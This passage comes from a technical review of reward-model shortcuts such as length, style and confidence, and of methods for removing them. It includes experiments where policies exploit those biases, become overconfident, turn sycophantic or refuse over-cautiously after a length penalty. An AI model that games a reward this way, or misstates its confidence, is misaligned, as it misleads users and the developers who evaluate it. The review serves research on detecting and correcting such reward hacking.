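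The Chinese company MiniMax used a similar remedy when training a commercial-scale model. Its technical report, *MiniMax-M1* (2025), describes reward models that preferred longer outputs to better concise ones, regardless of reasoning quality. Before training, the developers varied response lengths in the data, added adversarial examples and changed the model's architecture. These measures often looked adequate in offline tests but failed to stop the policy from exploiting length once it trained against the reward. The developers therefore monitored training for outputs that grew longer without any gain in task success, and recalibrated the reward model as soon as this happened. They also clipped and normalised the rewards to reduce the influence of extreme scores. The report gives no figures for how much this helped.

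## Methods for removing a shortcut from a reward model

MiniMax recalibrated its reward model while the policy was training, which requires constant monitoring. Most published methods try to remove the shortcut before that training starts, by changing the reward model's training pairs, the weight of each pair, the model's architecture, or the scores of the finished model.

### Changing the training pairs

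The simplest method is to balance the training pairs by length, as *LitBench* did with its stories, so that length alone doesn't predict which text was preferred. Balancing leaves less data for training and affects only the features that someone has balanced. It gave mixed results in the 2023 experiments by Singhal and colleagues.

Companies curate data on a much larger scale. According to *Patterning in Practice*, the usual approach is to collect more pairs and discard those that show an unwanted bias. The developers of Skywork-Reward-V2 selected their 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million. However, the tests with padded mathematics answers suggest that such curation can go too far.

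Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, target every feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, without having to list them. For each prompt, they borrow the chosen and rejected responses from two other prompts picked at random. Together with the prompt's own two responses, this makes six responses and 15 possible pairs, which they label as follows:

- The prompt's own two responses keep their original label (one pair).
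- One of the prompt's own responses beats any borrowed response (eight pairs).
- Two borrowed responses tie (six pairs).

In the eight pairs with one borrowed response, originally chosen and originally rejected responses appear equally often among the winners and the losers, so length and bold type can't predict the winner on average. If the longer response wins 65% of the original pairs, it wins (0.65 + 8 × 0.5)/9, or about 52%, of the nine pairs that have a winner.

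The ties discourage shortcuts more directly. RRM's reward model compares two responses at once and learns to give each side of a tie a probability of 0.5. For a Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of *d*, the equivalent loss is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

The loss is smallest when two equally irrelevant answers get the same reward (*d* = 0), so a bonus for bold type raises the loss whenever only one of them uses it.

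Most of the new pairs are easy, because one answer is on topic and the other isn't. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model on their 700,000 original pairs, ran it on half of the new pairs, and kept those where its prediction was off by at least 0.2. This left 2.4 million pairs in total. The filter is more likely to keep pairs on which a shortcut misled the ordinary model, which may be why the chosen responses in the final data were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones.

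Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain was largest on difficult chat prompts (51.5% to 65.6%), but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The table shows how the resulting policies performed against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended prompts. The length-controlled win rate uses regression to adjust for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Policy | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average characters |
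|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

These were large gains for 2024. With DPO, the plain win rate rose by only two points while answers became 29% shorter, so most of the length-controlled gain came from winning about as often with shorter answers. Leaving out the ties made little difference to the DPO policy.

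The new pairs dilute the shortcut but don't remove it, because the original pairs are still in the data with their original bias. The paper's proof that the augmented data removes any effect of prompt-independent features on the label therefore claims too much. The new pairs also give the reward model little information about which of two relevant answers is better. A shortcut that depends on the prompt, such as jargon in answers to doctors' questions, can also remain.

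A stricter remedy would be to train on pairs of relevant answers that differ only in the shortcut. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs designed to separate content quality from verbosity. *Patterning in Practice* cites a 2026 proof by Moya and others about ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in irrelevant features. In a simplified model, adding ties reduces the harm from those features without impairing the learning of relevant ones. Somebody still has to produce the pairs and make sure that the answers are equally good.

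### Giving some pairs less weight

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, keep every pair but reduce the weight of those in which the reward model's preference depends on surface features. Before training, a set of rules produces variants of each chosen response with features such as formatting, verbosity or tone neutralised and the content left as intact as possible. During training, the reward model scores the original and its variants. If *d* is the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and $d_k$ is the gap when variant *k* replaces the chosen response, the pair's sensitivity *s* and weight ω are

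$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|d-d_k| \;+\; \mu\,\frac{\#\{k: d_k<0\}}{K}, \qquad \omega = \max(0.1,\; 1-s)$$

The constant μ adds a penalty for variants that score below the rejected response. Suppose a chosen response with bold type scores 0.8 above the rejected response, and its only variant, without the bold type, scores 0.3 above it. The sensitivity is 0.5, so the pair counts half as much as usual.

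A chosen response that was already short and plain has little to neutralise, so its pair should keep nearly its full weight. By reweighting pairs, the method can weaken a shortcut without deleting data. If the longer response wins in 65% of a dataset's pairs, giving those pairs an average weight of 0.54 would balance them against the other 35%, since 0.65 × 0.54 is about 0.35.

The weights must be recalculated as the model trains. On the hard split of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, a four-billion-parameter model scored 41.3% with ordinary training. Weights calculated before training lowered the score to 38.5%, because the model had not yet learned the shortcuts they were supposed to detect. Recalculating them throughout training raised the score to 50.0%. The method still depends on rules that may delete useful content, and it tests only the chosen responses.

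*Patterning in Practice* starts from the benchmark results that the developer wants. Its researchers train a reward model, sample many slightly altered versions of its parameters, and record each version's loss on the training pairs and on the benchmark. If the versions that do better on a certain pair also do better on the hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve hard accuracy. The susceptibility of benchmark loss φ to pair *j* measures this:

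$$\chi_j = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\; \ell_j - L)$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the loss on the pair and *L* is the average loss on all pairs. With a matrix χ of susceptibilities for several benchmark losses and a list *dμ* of the desired changes in those losses, the weight of each pair is

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger}d\mu)_j$$

where χ† is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix and α sets the strength. The researchers then retrain the reward model on the weighted data. Their main target was a higher loss on the easy split and lower losses on the normal and hard ones. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and they swapped the labels of those pairs.

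The table shows changes in RM-Bench accuracy, in percentage points. SteerRM, which *Patterning in Practice* uses for comparison, suppresses internal features linked to Markdown in an already trained reward model. The methods started from different reward models, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaCF, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +3.8 | +8.7 |
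| DynaCF, Qwen3-8B | +0.1 | +1.4 | +4.6 |
| Susceptibilities, three targets | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Susceptibilities, fifteen targets | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 |
| SteerRM, Tulu-3-8B-RM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 |

A reward model that stops rewarding style should do worse on the easy split, where style points to the right answer, so a drop there is not necessarily damage. The gap between the easy and hard splits is a better measure of how much the model still relies on style. The three-target weights cut this gap from 45 points to 17, while DynaCF cut it only from 50 to 41 for the smaller model. DynaCF's gain on the normal split suggests that its model also became better at recognising correct answers.

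The three-target weights lowered easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, where the correct response is to answer. The researchers traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a much longer answer was preferred to a short refusal. The average weight of these pairs had fallen to 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44 points to 13. Using separate targets for each type of prompt nearly eliminated the drop, but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points.

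RM-Bench supplied both the targets and the main test, so gains on it probably overstate the improvement elsewhere. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, but the resulting weights can be reused in other models. The weights calculated for the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 in a larger one, but by only 2.8 in a Llama model.

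### Separate scores for quality and length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, leave the data alone and give the reward model two output heads, one for quality and one for length. Both heads read the same activations. The usual Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum of their scores, $r = r_Q + r_L$, and an additional loss pushes them apart:

$$L_{\text{length}} = |\rho(r_Q, \text{len})| - \rho(r_L, \text{len})$$

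Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses. Training lowers this loss by making the length score correlate with the number of tokens and reducing the quality score's correlation with it. Another term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only $r_Q$.

In the earlier example with a quality detector and a separate length bonus of 0.62, the length head would learn the bonus and the quality head would learn the rest. Discarding the length head would then not reduce accuracy. In the paper's experiment with a seven-billion-parameter model, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students compared policies with similar average response lengths and preferred those trained with ODIN to those trained with a length penalty.

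A reward model can still use length even when its scores have zero correlation with length. The table splits accuracy by which response was longer. The HH-RLHF rows come from *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, which compared ODIN with its own method.

| Data | Reward model | All pairs | Chosen longer | Chosen shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Ordinary | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
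| OpenAssistant | ODIN | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Ordinary | 70.8% | 80.1% | 58.7% |
| HH-RLHF | ODIN | 70.3% | 78.7% | 60.0% |
| HH-RLHF | Fitted curve | 69.0% | 71.2% | 67.4% |

On both datasets, ODIN still did much better when the chosen response was longer. One possible reason is that it measures the correlation between length and score across responses to different prompts. If prompts with long answers tend to get low scores, the overall correlation can be zero even though the longer of two answers to the same prompt usually scores higher. The correlation also captures only straight-line relationships.

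*Bias Fitting* addresses the second problem. A small network learns to predict the reward from length alone, and the reward model is then trained to be uncorrelated with that prediction. The fitted curve rose steeply up to 100 tokens and more slowly up to 200, with no clear trend after that. The method greatly reduced the gap between the two groups of pairs but lowered overall accuracy by nearly two points. In best-of-8 selection, its length-controlled win rate was 72.8%, compared with 71.6% for ODIN and 70.3% for the ordinary reward model.

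Other methods add a regularisation penalty without adding a head. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, a stronger penalty moved shorter responses up the reward model's ranking of 50 responses to the same prompt.

### Separating features that nobody has named

ODIN works only for a feature that the developer can measure. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) presents CausalRM, which doesn't need that measurement. An encoder turns the reward model's activations into two sets of numbers, called causal and non-causal, and the score depends only on the causal set. A second head is trained to predict the preference from the non-causal set, while the encoder is trained to make that head fail. A decoder reconstructs the original activations from both sets, which discourages the encoder from discarding information. Further penalties limit how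 much information each set carries.

In an ordinary test on dialogue data, accuracy rose from 70.6% for a standard reward model to 72.3%. In a more revealing test, Yang and colleagues planted a shortcut by adding the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair had the prefix, it was the chosen one 94% of the time. In the test data, 30% of both the chosen and the rejected responses had the prefix.

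| Reward model | Trained on original data | Trained with the planted prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| GoalRM | 71.1% | 62.2% |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% |

In 42% of the test pairs, only one response has the prefix. A model that always chose that response would get half of these pairs right, and with its usual accuracy on the rest it would score about 62% overall. The standard model scored slightly lower, so it had probably come to rely on the prefix almost completely. CausalRM's accuracy fell by less than two points.

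Its theory doesn't fully explain this success. The prefix predicts the label in the training data, so the preference loss favours putting it in the causal set. The opposing head makes this more likely by penalising the encoder for leaving anything predictive in the non-causal set. The limit on information in the causal set makes it less likely, and may be responsible for much of the robustness. InfoRM, which has such a limit but no second set, lost only four points. It is unclear why the limit would remove such a predictive cue, or whether it would work as well on a shortcut spread across the whole text.

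Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on RRM, adding the same prefix to 10% of the chosen responses. Best-of-*n* selection then picked responses with the prefix less often with RRM than with an ordinary reward model.

### Correcting a finished reward model

Retraining is expensive, and many developers use reward models that someone else has trained. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores instead. They estimate the reward that a response would be expected to get from its length alone, and subtract it:

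$$r_{\text{calibrated}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat{r}(\text{len}(y))$$

According to *Bias Fitting*, the method gets its estimate from a linear regression on responses of similar length. It needs only scored responses, without preference labels or access to the model's internals.

Calibrating rewards by regression on length can create a bias against length when the data mixes prompts, because the regression then picks up the correlation that pooling creates between length and reward. If it attributed one point of reward to each extra 100 words for this reason alone, a 300-word essay would lose a point relative to an equally good 200-word essay on the same topic.

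Fein and colleagues correct the activations rather than the scores, a method they call mechanistic reward shaping. They run the reward model on padded and concise versions of correct mathematics answers and average the final activations *h* for each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction *p* that represents padding. They then remove the part of each activation that lies along this direction:

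$$p = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{padded}} - \bar{h}_{\text{concise}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{padded}} - \bar{h}_{\text{concise}} \rVert}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The strength α is usually 1. If the score is a weighted sum of the activations, $r = w^{\top}h + b$, the corrected score is

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)(w^{\top}p)$$

The last factor is the weight that the reward model gives to the padding direction. The correction removes a bonus for padding if this weight is positive and a penalty if it is negative, so it can help both an older model that favours long answers and a newer one that has overcorrected. At full strength, replacing *w* once with $w - (w^{\top}p)\,p$ gives the same result, so the correction need not slow the model down.

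In the mathematics test, the correction narrowed the accuracy gap between padded and ordinary answers. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the loss was not significant, but they would have accepted a loss of up to five points, which is the gap between the first and fifth models on that leaderboard.

Fein and colleagues also tested the method on best-of-64 selection with open-ended prompts. The average size of the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five reward models. The method did better on both measures than Huang and colleagues' calibration, as one would expect if pooling prompts had distorted the calibration. However, they had to estimate a new padding direction from open-ended answers instead of reusing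 the one from mathematics.

The right correction strength also varies between models. Removing the directions associated with low-, medium- and high-confidence labels raised the correlation between the favoured label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the same correction lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while a correction half as strong left it unchanged. Some of what the directions represented was evidently useful to that model.

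The method failed on sycophancy. Removing a direction for agreement with the user made the reward models less likely to favour a user's wrong suggestion, but it also made them less likely to favour right ones or had other trade-offs. Fein and colleagues expect the same difficulty with the style of particular language models, because style is hard to separate from content and may not lie along a single direction. If they are right, authorship shortcuts will be hard to remove this way, since they reach the reward model mainly through style.

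### When a longer answer is the better one

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that these corrections treat length as irrelevant to every prompt, so the reward model will misjudge answers to questions that call for detail.

A small calculation shows how this can happen in a method like ODIN. Suppose completeness and length both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The part of completeness that is uncorrelated with length is completeness minus 0.6 times length. An answer one unit above average on both scores 0.4, while an equally complete answer of average length scores 1. The lower score is reasonable if the longer answer could have been shorter and just as complete, but not if answering the question fully required the extra length.

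Bu and colleagues tested ODIN and length balancing on WebGPT, along with their own method, ALBM. Like ODIN, ALBM has a quality score and a length score, but it keeps the length score and adds a third head that reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + g(x)\,r_L(x,y)$$

If *g* is near zero, the length score hardly matters, and a large *g* favours longer answers.

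| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen longer | Chosen not longer | Score-length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 0.51 |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | −0.11 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | −0.07 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | −0.02 |

Balancing and ODIN lowered overall accuracy, as the objection predicts, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Bu and colleagues call a prompt "length-sensitive" whenever the rater chose the longer answer, without checking whether the prompt called for detail. If raters often choose long answers because they look more thorough, removing the preference for length will lower accuracy on the raters' labels even when the corrected model is better at judging quality.

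The collapse on harmless prompts in *Patterning in Practice* is better evidence for the objection. The right response to those prompts was a full answer rather than a refusal, so a correction aimed at length and style removed a relevant difference between the two.

ALBM was more accurate than the ordinary reward model on WebGPT and on a subset of HH-RLHF, but less accurate on Stack (59.1% against 60.7%) and with two other base models. It was more accurate than ODIN and length balancing in every setting. GPT-4o preferred the ALBM-trained policy's answers to those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model in 37% of comparisons, and the reverse in 28%. The ordinary policy's answers were longer (261 tokens against 228), so a preference for longer answers in the judge would not explain this result. Such a preference might explain part of ALBM's lead over the other two corrected policies,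 whose answers were shorter than ALBM's.

Bu and colleagues also measured how much each reward model's choices depended on length in four Reddit communities. ALBM's reliance on length followed the differences in readers' votes more closely than ODIN's did. The head *g* could be learning which communities need detailed answers, or only which ones reward length. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to ask people how much detail each prompt needs before showing them any answers.

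Fein and colleagues avoid part of this problem by deriving their padding direction from answers that are all correct and differ mainly in wordiness. The direction should therefore represent extra words more than extra content. For an open-ended question, a developer would need pairs of answers that cover the same points at different lengths.

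## How removing one bias can shift optimisation to another

Most of the corrections in the previous section target one feature, usually length. A reward model may have other biases too, and a policy may exploit those more once longer responses no longer raise its reward. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Max Lamparth, Daniel Fein and colleagues, gives this problem its name and reports a small training experiment in which it seems to have happened.

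### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama chat model against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the padding tests. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that draws a group of responses to each prompt (four in this case) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. From each reward they subtracted a penalty for length:

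$$r_{\text{penalised}} = r - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each value, each with a different random seed. Each policy then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA, stating how likely each TriviaQA answer was to be right. The table shows averages over the four seeds.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
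|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| AUC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended without reducing MMLU accuracy. But at λ = 8, the policies got far more trivia questions wrong, while their stated confidence rose slightly. That confidence also became less reliable at separating right answers from wrong ones (measured by AUC). Training without the penalty caused none of these problems, so the penalty is responsible. Sycophancy (last row) showed no clear trend.

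Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to reward models' tendency to score hedged answers lower, which makes dropping hedges an easy way to save tokens. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy. The researchers did not test whether lower scores for hedged answers caused the change, and they measured confidence on trivia questions, not on the training prompts.

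The penalty may simply have damaged the policy. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a study of reasoning models, reports that adding a length penalty to a reward for correct answers often lowers performance, and attributes this to how the penalty interacts with question difficulty and the other answers in the group. The penalty in the GRPO experiment was also strong. Ordinary training had lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, while λ = 8 made them 22 tokens shorter than before training, so the penalty replaced a preference for long answers with one for short answers.

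The main experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The average trivia accuracy across the four runs at λ = 8 was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 52%. The paper cites 2025 work by Miao and others, who tried the same kind of penalty on three larger policies. Win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining reward hacking took the form of over-cautious refusals. That evidence is qualitative and suggests a different side effect.

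Controlling length does not always visibly harm performance. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the length of an eight-billion-parameter policy's responses from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A method that rescales rewards within each group kept them at 1,178 tokens while raising the policy's score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 77.2 to 92.8. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found that policies trained on length-corrected reward models kept their reasoning and knowledge scores. But such scores may not show a change in confidence, just as MMLU did not show the drop in trivia accuracy.

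### Linear reliance

To compare corrections, Lamparth and colleagues define how much a reward model relies on each feature. They take the responses in an audit distribution and find the weighted sum of features that best predicts the reward. The weights are the model's linear reliance:

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r]$$

Here Φ lists the feature values of a response, and the averages run over the audit distribution. This is an ordinary regression of reward on length, confidence and whatever else is on the list. The simplest correction for feature *i*, called a projection, subtracts its share:

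$$r' = r - g_i\,\phi_i$$

If the regression gives length a weight of 0.5, the correction subtracts 0.5 times the length from every score. Rerunning the regression on the same responses then gives length a weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. The correction therefore always passes a test for linear length bias on those responses, regardless of how it affects a policy trained on the corrected scores.

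A reward model's reliance on a feature can differ on responses unlike those used to estimate it. The curve in *Bias Fitting* flattened out for longer answers, so a correction based on the slope for short answers would penalise length when the policy writes long ones. In a simulation where the reward included the square of one feature, Lamparth and colleagues lowered that feature's average in the audit data by 1.5 standard deviations. The estimated reliance changed from 1.0 to −1.4, so the correction added a bonus for the feature.

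### Five possible outcomes

A reward correction should be judged by the policy it produces. Lamparth and colleagues compare the policy optimised against the original reward with the one optimised against the corrected reward, checking whether true quality changed and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed.

| Change in quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
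|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

They classify the GRPO result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution because confidence rose and trivia accuracy fell. The label requires only that both changes occurred, not that the extra confidence caused the errors. Because the scheme uses averages, it would also miss a policy that became more confident on half of its answers and less confident on the rest.

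Whether a feature is spurious or relevant can be disputed. Formally, a feature is spurious if expected quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are fixed. Length often doesn't meet this definition because a longer answer can be more complete. The paper resolves this by treating any feature a developer sets out to remove as one the developer has declared spurious.

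Confidence is also hard to classify as spurious or relevant, since a confident tone is useful when the answer is right. If it counted as relevant, the GRPO result would be classed as overcorrection, because no other spurious feature the researchers measured changed significantly. The policy would be just as bad, but a developer might draw a different conclusion about the cause.

### A reward with three features

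Suppose the reward is quality plus 0.5 times length plus 0.3 times confidence, and β is 0.5. In the starting policy's responses, the three features are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.2, 1 and 1. By the reweighting formula, each feature's average rises by its weight times its variance, divided by β. The KL divergence is half the sum of the squared rises, with each rise measured in its feature's standard deviations.

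| | Original reward | Length removed, same β | Length removed, same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Rise in length | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in confidence | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| Rise in quality | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| KL divergence | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

With β fixed, removing length from the reward doesn't change the rise in confidence or quality, and the policy stays closer to its starting point. If the developer then lowers β until the policy has moved as far as before, the shift in each remaining feature grows by a factor of √(0.76/0.26), or 1.71. Confidence rises by 1.03 instead of 0.60, and quality by 0.14 instead of 0.08. In the table of outcomes, the same correction counts as having no effect at a fixed β and as a success with side effects at a fixed KL divergence.

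A developer can get the result in the last column without intending to. Removing length reduces the standard deviation of the reward from 0.62 to 0.36. Many training systems divide rewards by their standard deviation to keep training stable, which enlarges the remaining differences by the same factor of 1.71. Best-of-*n* has a similar effect because it depends only on the ranking of the responses. With 16 responses, removing length increases the rise in confidence from 0.86 to 1.47 and the rise in quality from 0.11 to 0.20.

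Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after a correction. A change in the scale of the scores affects the policy like a change in β, but ranking accuracy doesn't measure it.

### Why tests on fixed responses cannot settle it

In the example, the features were independent. When they are correlated, removing length changes the others even at a fixed β, and the direction depends on the policy. Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove that no score on an audit distribution can always tell the outcomes apart. The argument has four steps:

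1. Fix the audit distribution, the reward and the correction. In the audit responses, length, confidence and quality are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is their sum, and the correction removes length.
2. Any score on the audit distribution depends only on the original rewards, the corrected rewards, the true quality and the features of those responses. It will be the same whichever policy the developer trains later.
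3. Take several starting policies whose responses differ in how length correlates with confidence and quality. Removing length from the reward changes the average of each other feature by minus its covariance with length, divided by β.
4. Choose the correlations so that the same correction leads to a different outcome for each policy.

The table below shows the four policies in the proof with β = 0.5. The proof allows any small positive correlation between length and quality for the third policy, and the table uses 0.25.

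| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | +1 | Success with side effects |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | Overcorrection |

Setting both correlations to zero gives the fifth outcome, no effect. Knowing the true quality of every audit response doesn't help, because it doesn't show how length correlates with quality in the policy's own responses. Matching the test pairs on length doesn't help either, since it only changes which fixed responses the developer looks at.

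Confidence falls in the third row. This still counts as substitution, because the definition includes any change in another spurious feature, even when the policy exploits that feature less. This is an odd use of the word, but the proof doesn't depend on it. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 1 and the rest of the row would stay the same.

A length penalty could encourage models to endorse a user's behaviour if endorsing responses tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern in 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit users who described a personal conflict and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter on average than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the post. When the models were also asked for a separate one-word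 verdict, the link between a verdict in the user's favour and the length of the full response was too weak to be reliable.

The proof does not apply if the audit responses come from the starting policy and the developer knows β, because the developer can then reweight the responses by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the optimised policy would write. This works only for mild optimisation. In the three-feature example, where the policy optimised on the original reward has a KL divergence of 0.76, reweighting 1,000 responses to match that policy is about as precise as using 220 ordinary ones. At a KL divergence of 5, it would be less precise than using one.

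Audit scores can still be useful despite the theorem. The paper cites an experiment in which Wen and others trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-*n* and 0.61 with those of PPO. But a score that predicts results fairly well on average may still not show whether a particular correction worked.

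A developer can tell which outcome in the table occurred by measuring the optimised policies' outputs, because the outcomes are defined by the change in quality and the changes in other features. Measuring quality is the hard part. If MMLU had been the only measure in the GRPO experiment, the result would have looked like neutral substitution.

### Two length corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections. Huang and colleagues' calibration subtracts the reward expected from length alone, and Fein and colleagues' method removes a padding direction from the activations. Five reward models each selected the best of 64 responses to open-ended prompts. The table shows the average correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt, and the length-controlled win rate against the uncorrected reward model's selections.

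| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
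| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

When the researchers pooled all prompts, calibration cut the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, where best-of-*n* makes its choices, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three reward models switched from favouring long answers to favouring short ones. On school mathematics, calibration instead left all five models favouring longer answers, and the accuracy of the AllenAI model's selected answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

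This is good evidence that a pooled test can hide what a correction does. It is not evidence of substitution, because the researchers did not measure confidence or any other untargeted feature in the selected answers. The win rates for calibration are all within two points of 50%, and the reward model with the largest reversal, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, had the best win rate. Lamparth and Fein also helped develop the padding method. They ran the calibration at one fixed strength without tuning it for each reward model.

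### What 30 published methods measured

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the retests above. Another twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out side effects. For the remaining thirteen, the evidence did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimised policy's outputs.

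No method therefore had enough evidence to count as a clean success. This reflects what the papers measured, and most of the methods may work well. Some classifications also involve judgement. One of the five is a length-penalised version of DPO by Park and others, whose win rate on a summarisation task fell from about 56% to 45%. Park and others called the drop statistically insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Each setting had only one training run.

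### Recommended checks

The paper turns its results into advice for anyone who proposes a correction:

- Use the corrected reward in best-of-*n* or a short training run, and compare the outputs with those from the uncorrected reward.
- Measure quality with a judge that does not share the reward's criteria, and track at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Repeat the comparison with at least two starting policies from different model families.
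- Estimate the correction on more than one audit distribution, such as one labelled by people and one by an LLM judge.
- Report correlations within prompts as well as pooled ones.
- If quality does not improve, try weaker versions of the correction.

The last check helps to find the cause. If subtracting half of the length term gives a better policy than subtracting none, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction was probably removing something useful. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) varied the strength of a length correction applied to a continuous reward in training on mathematics problems. One extreme shortened the responses, the other lengthened them, and both hurt accuracy. No setting in between produced a large, lasting gain.

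These checks take more resources than running a benchmark, but best-of-*n* needs no training, so even a small team could run the first two. The GRPO experiment doesn't meet the third because it used a single starting policy. Even a developer who follows the whole list can rule out substitution only among the features measured. If the GRPO experiment had tracked only length and sycophancy, it would have missed the rise in confidence.
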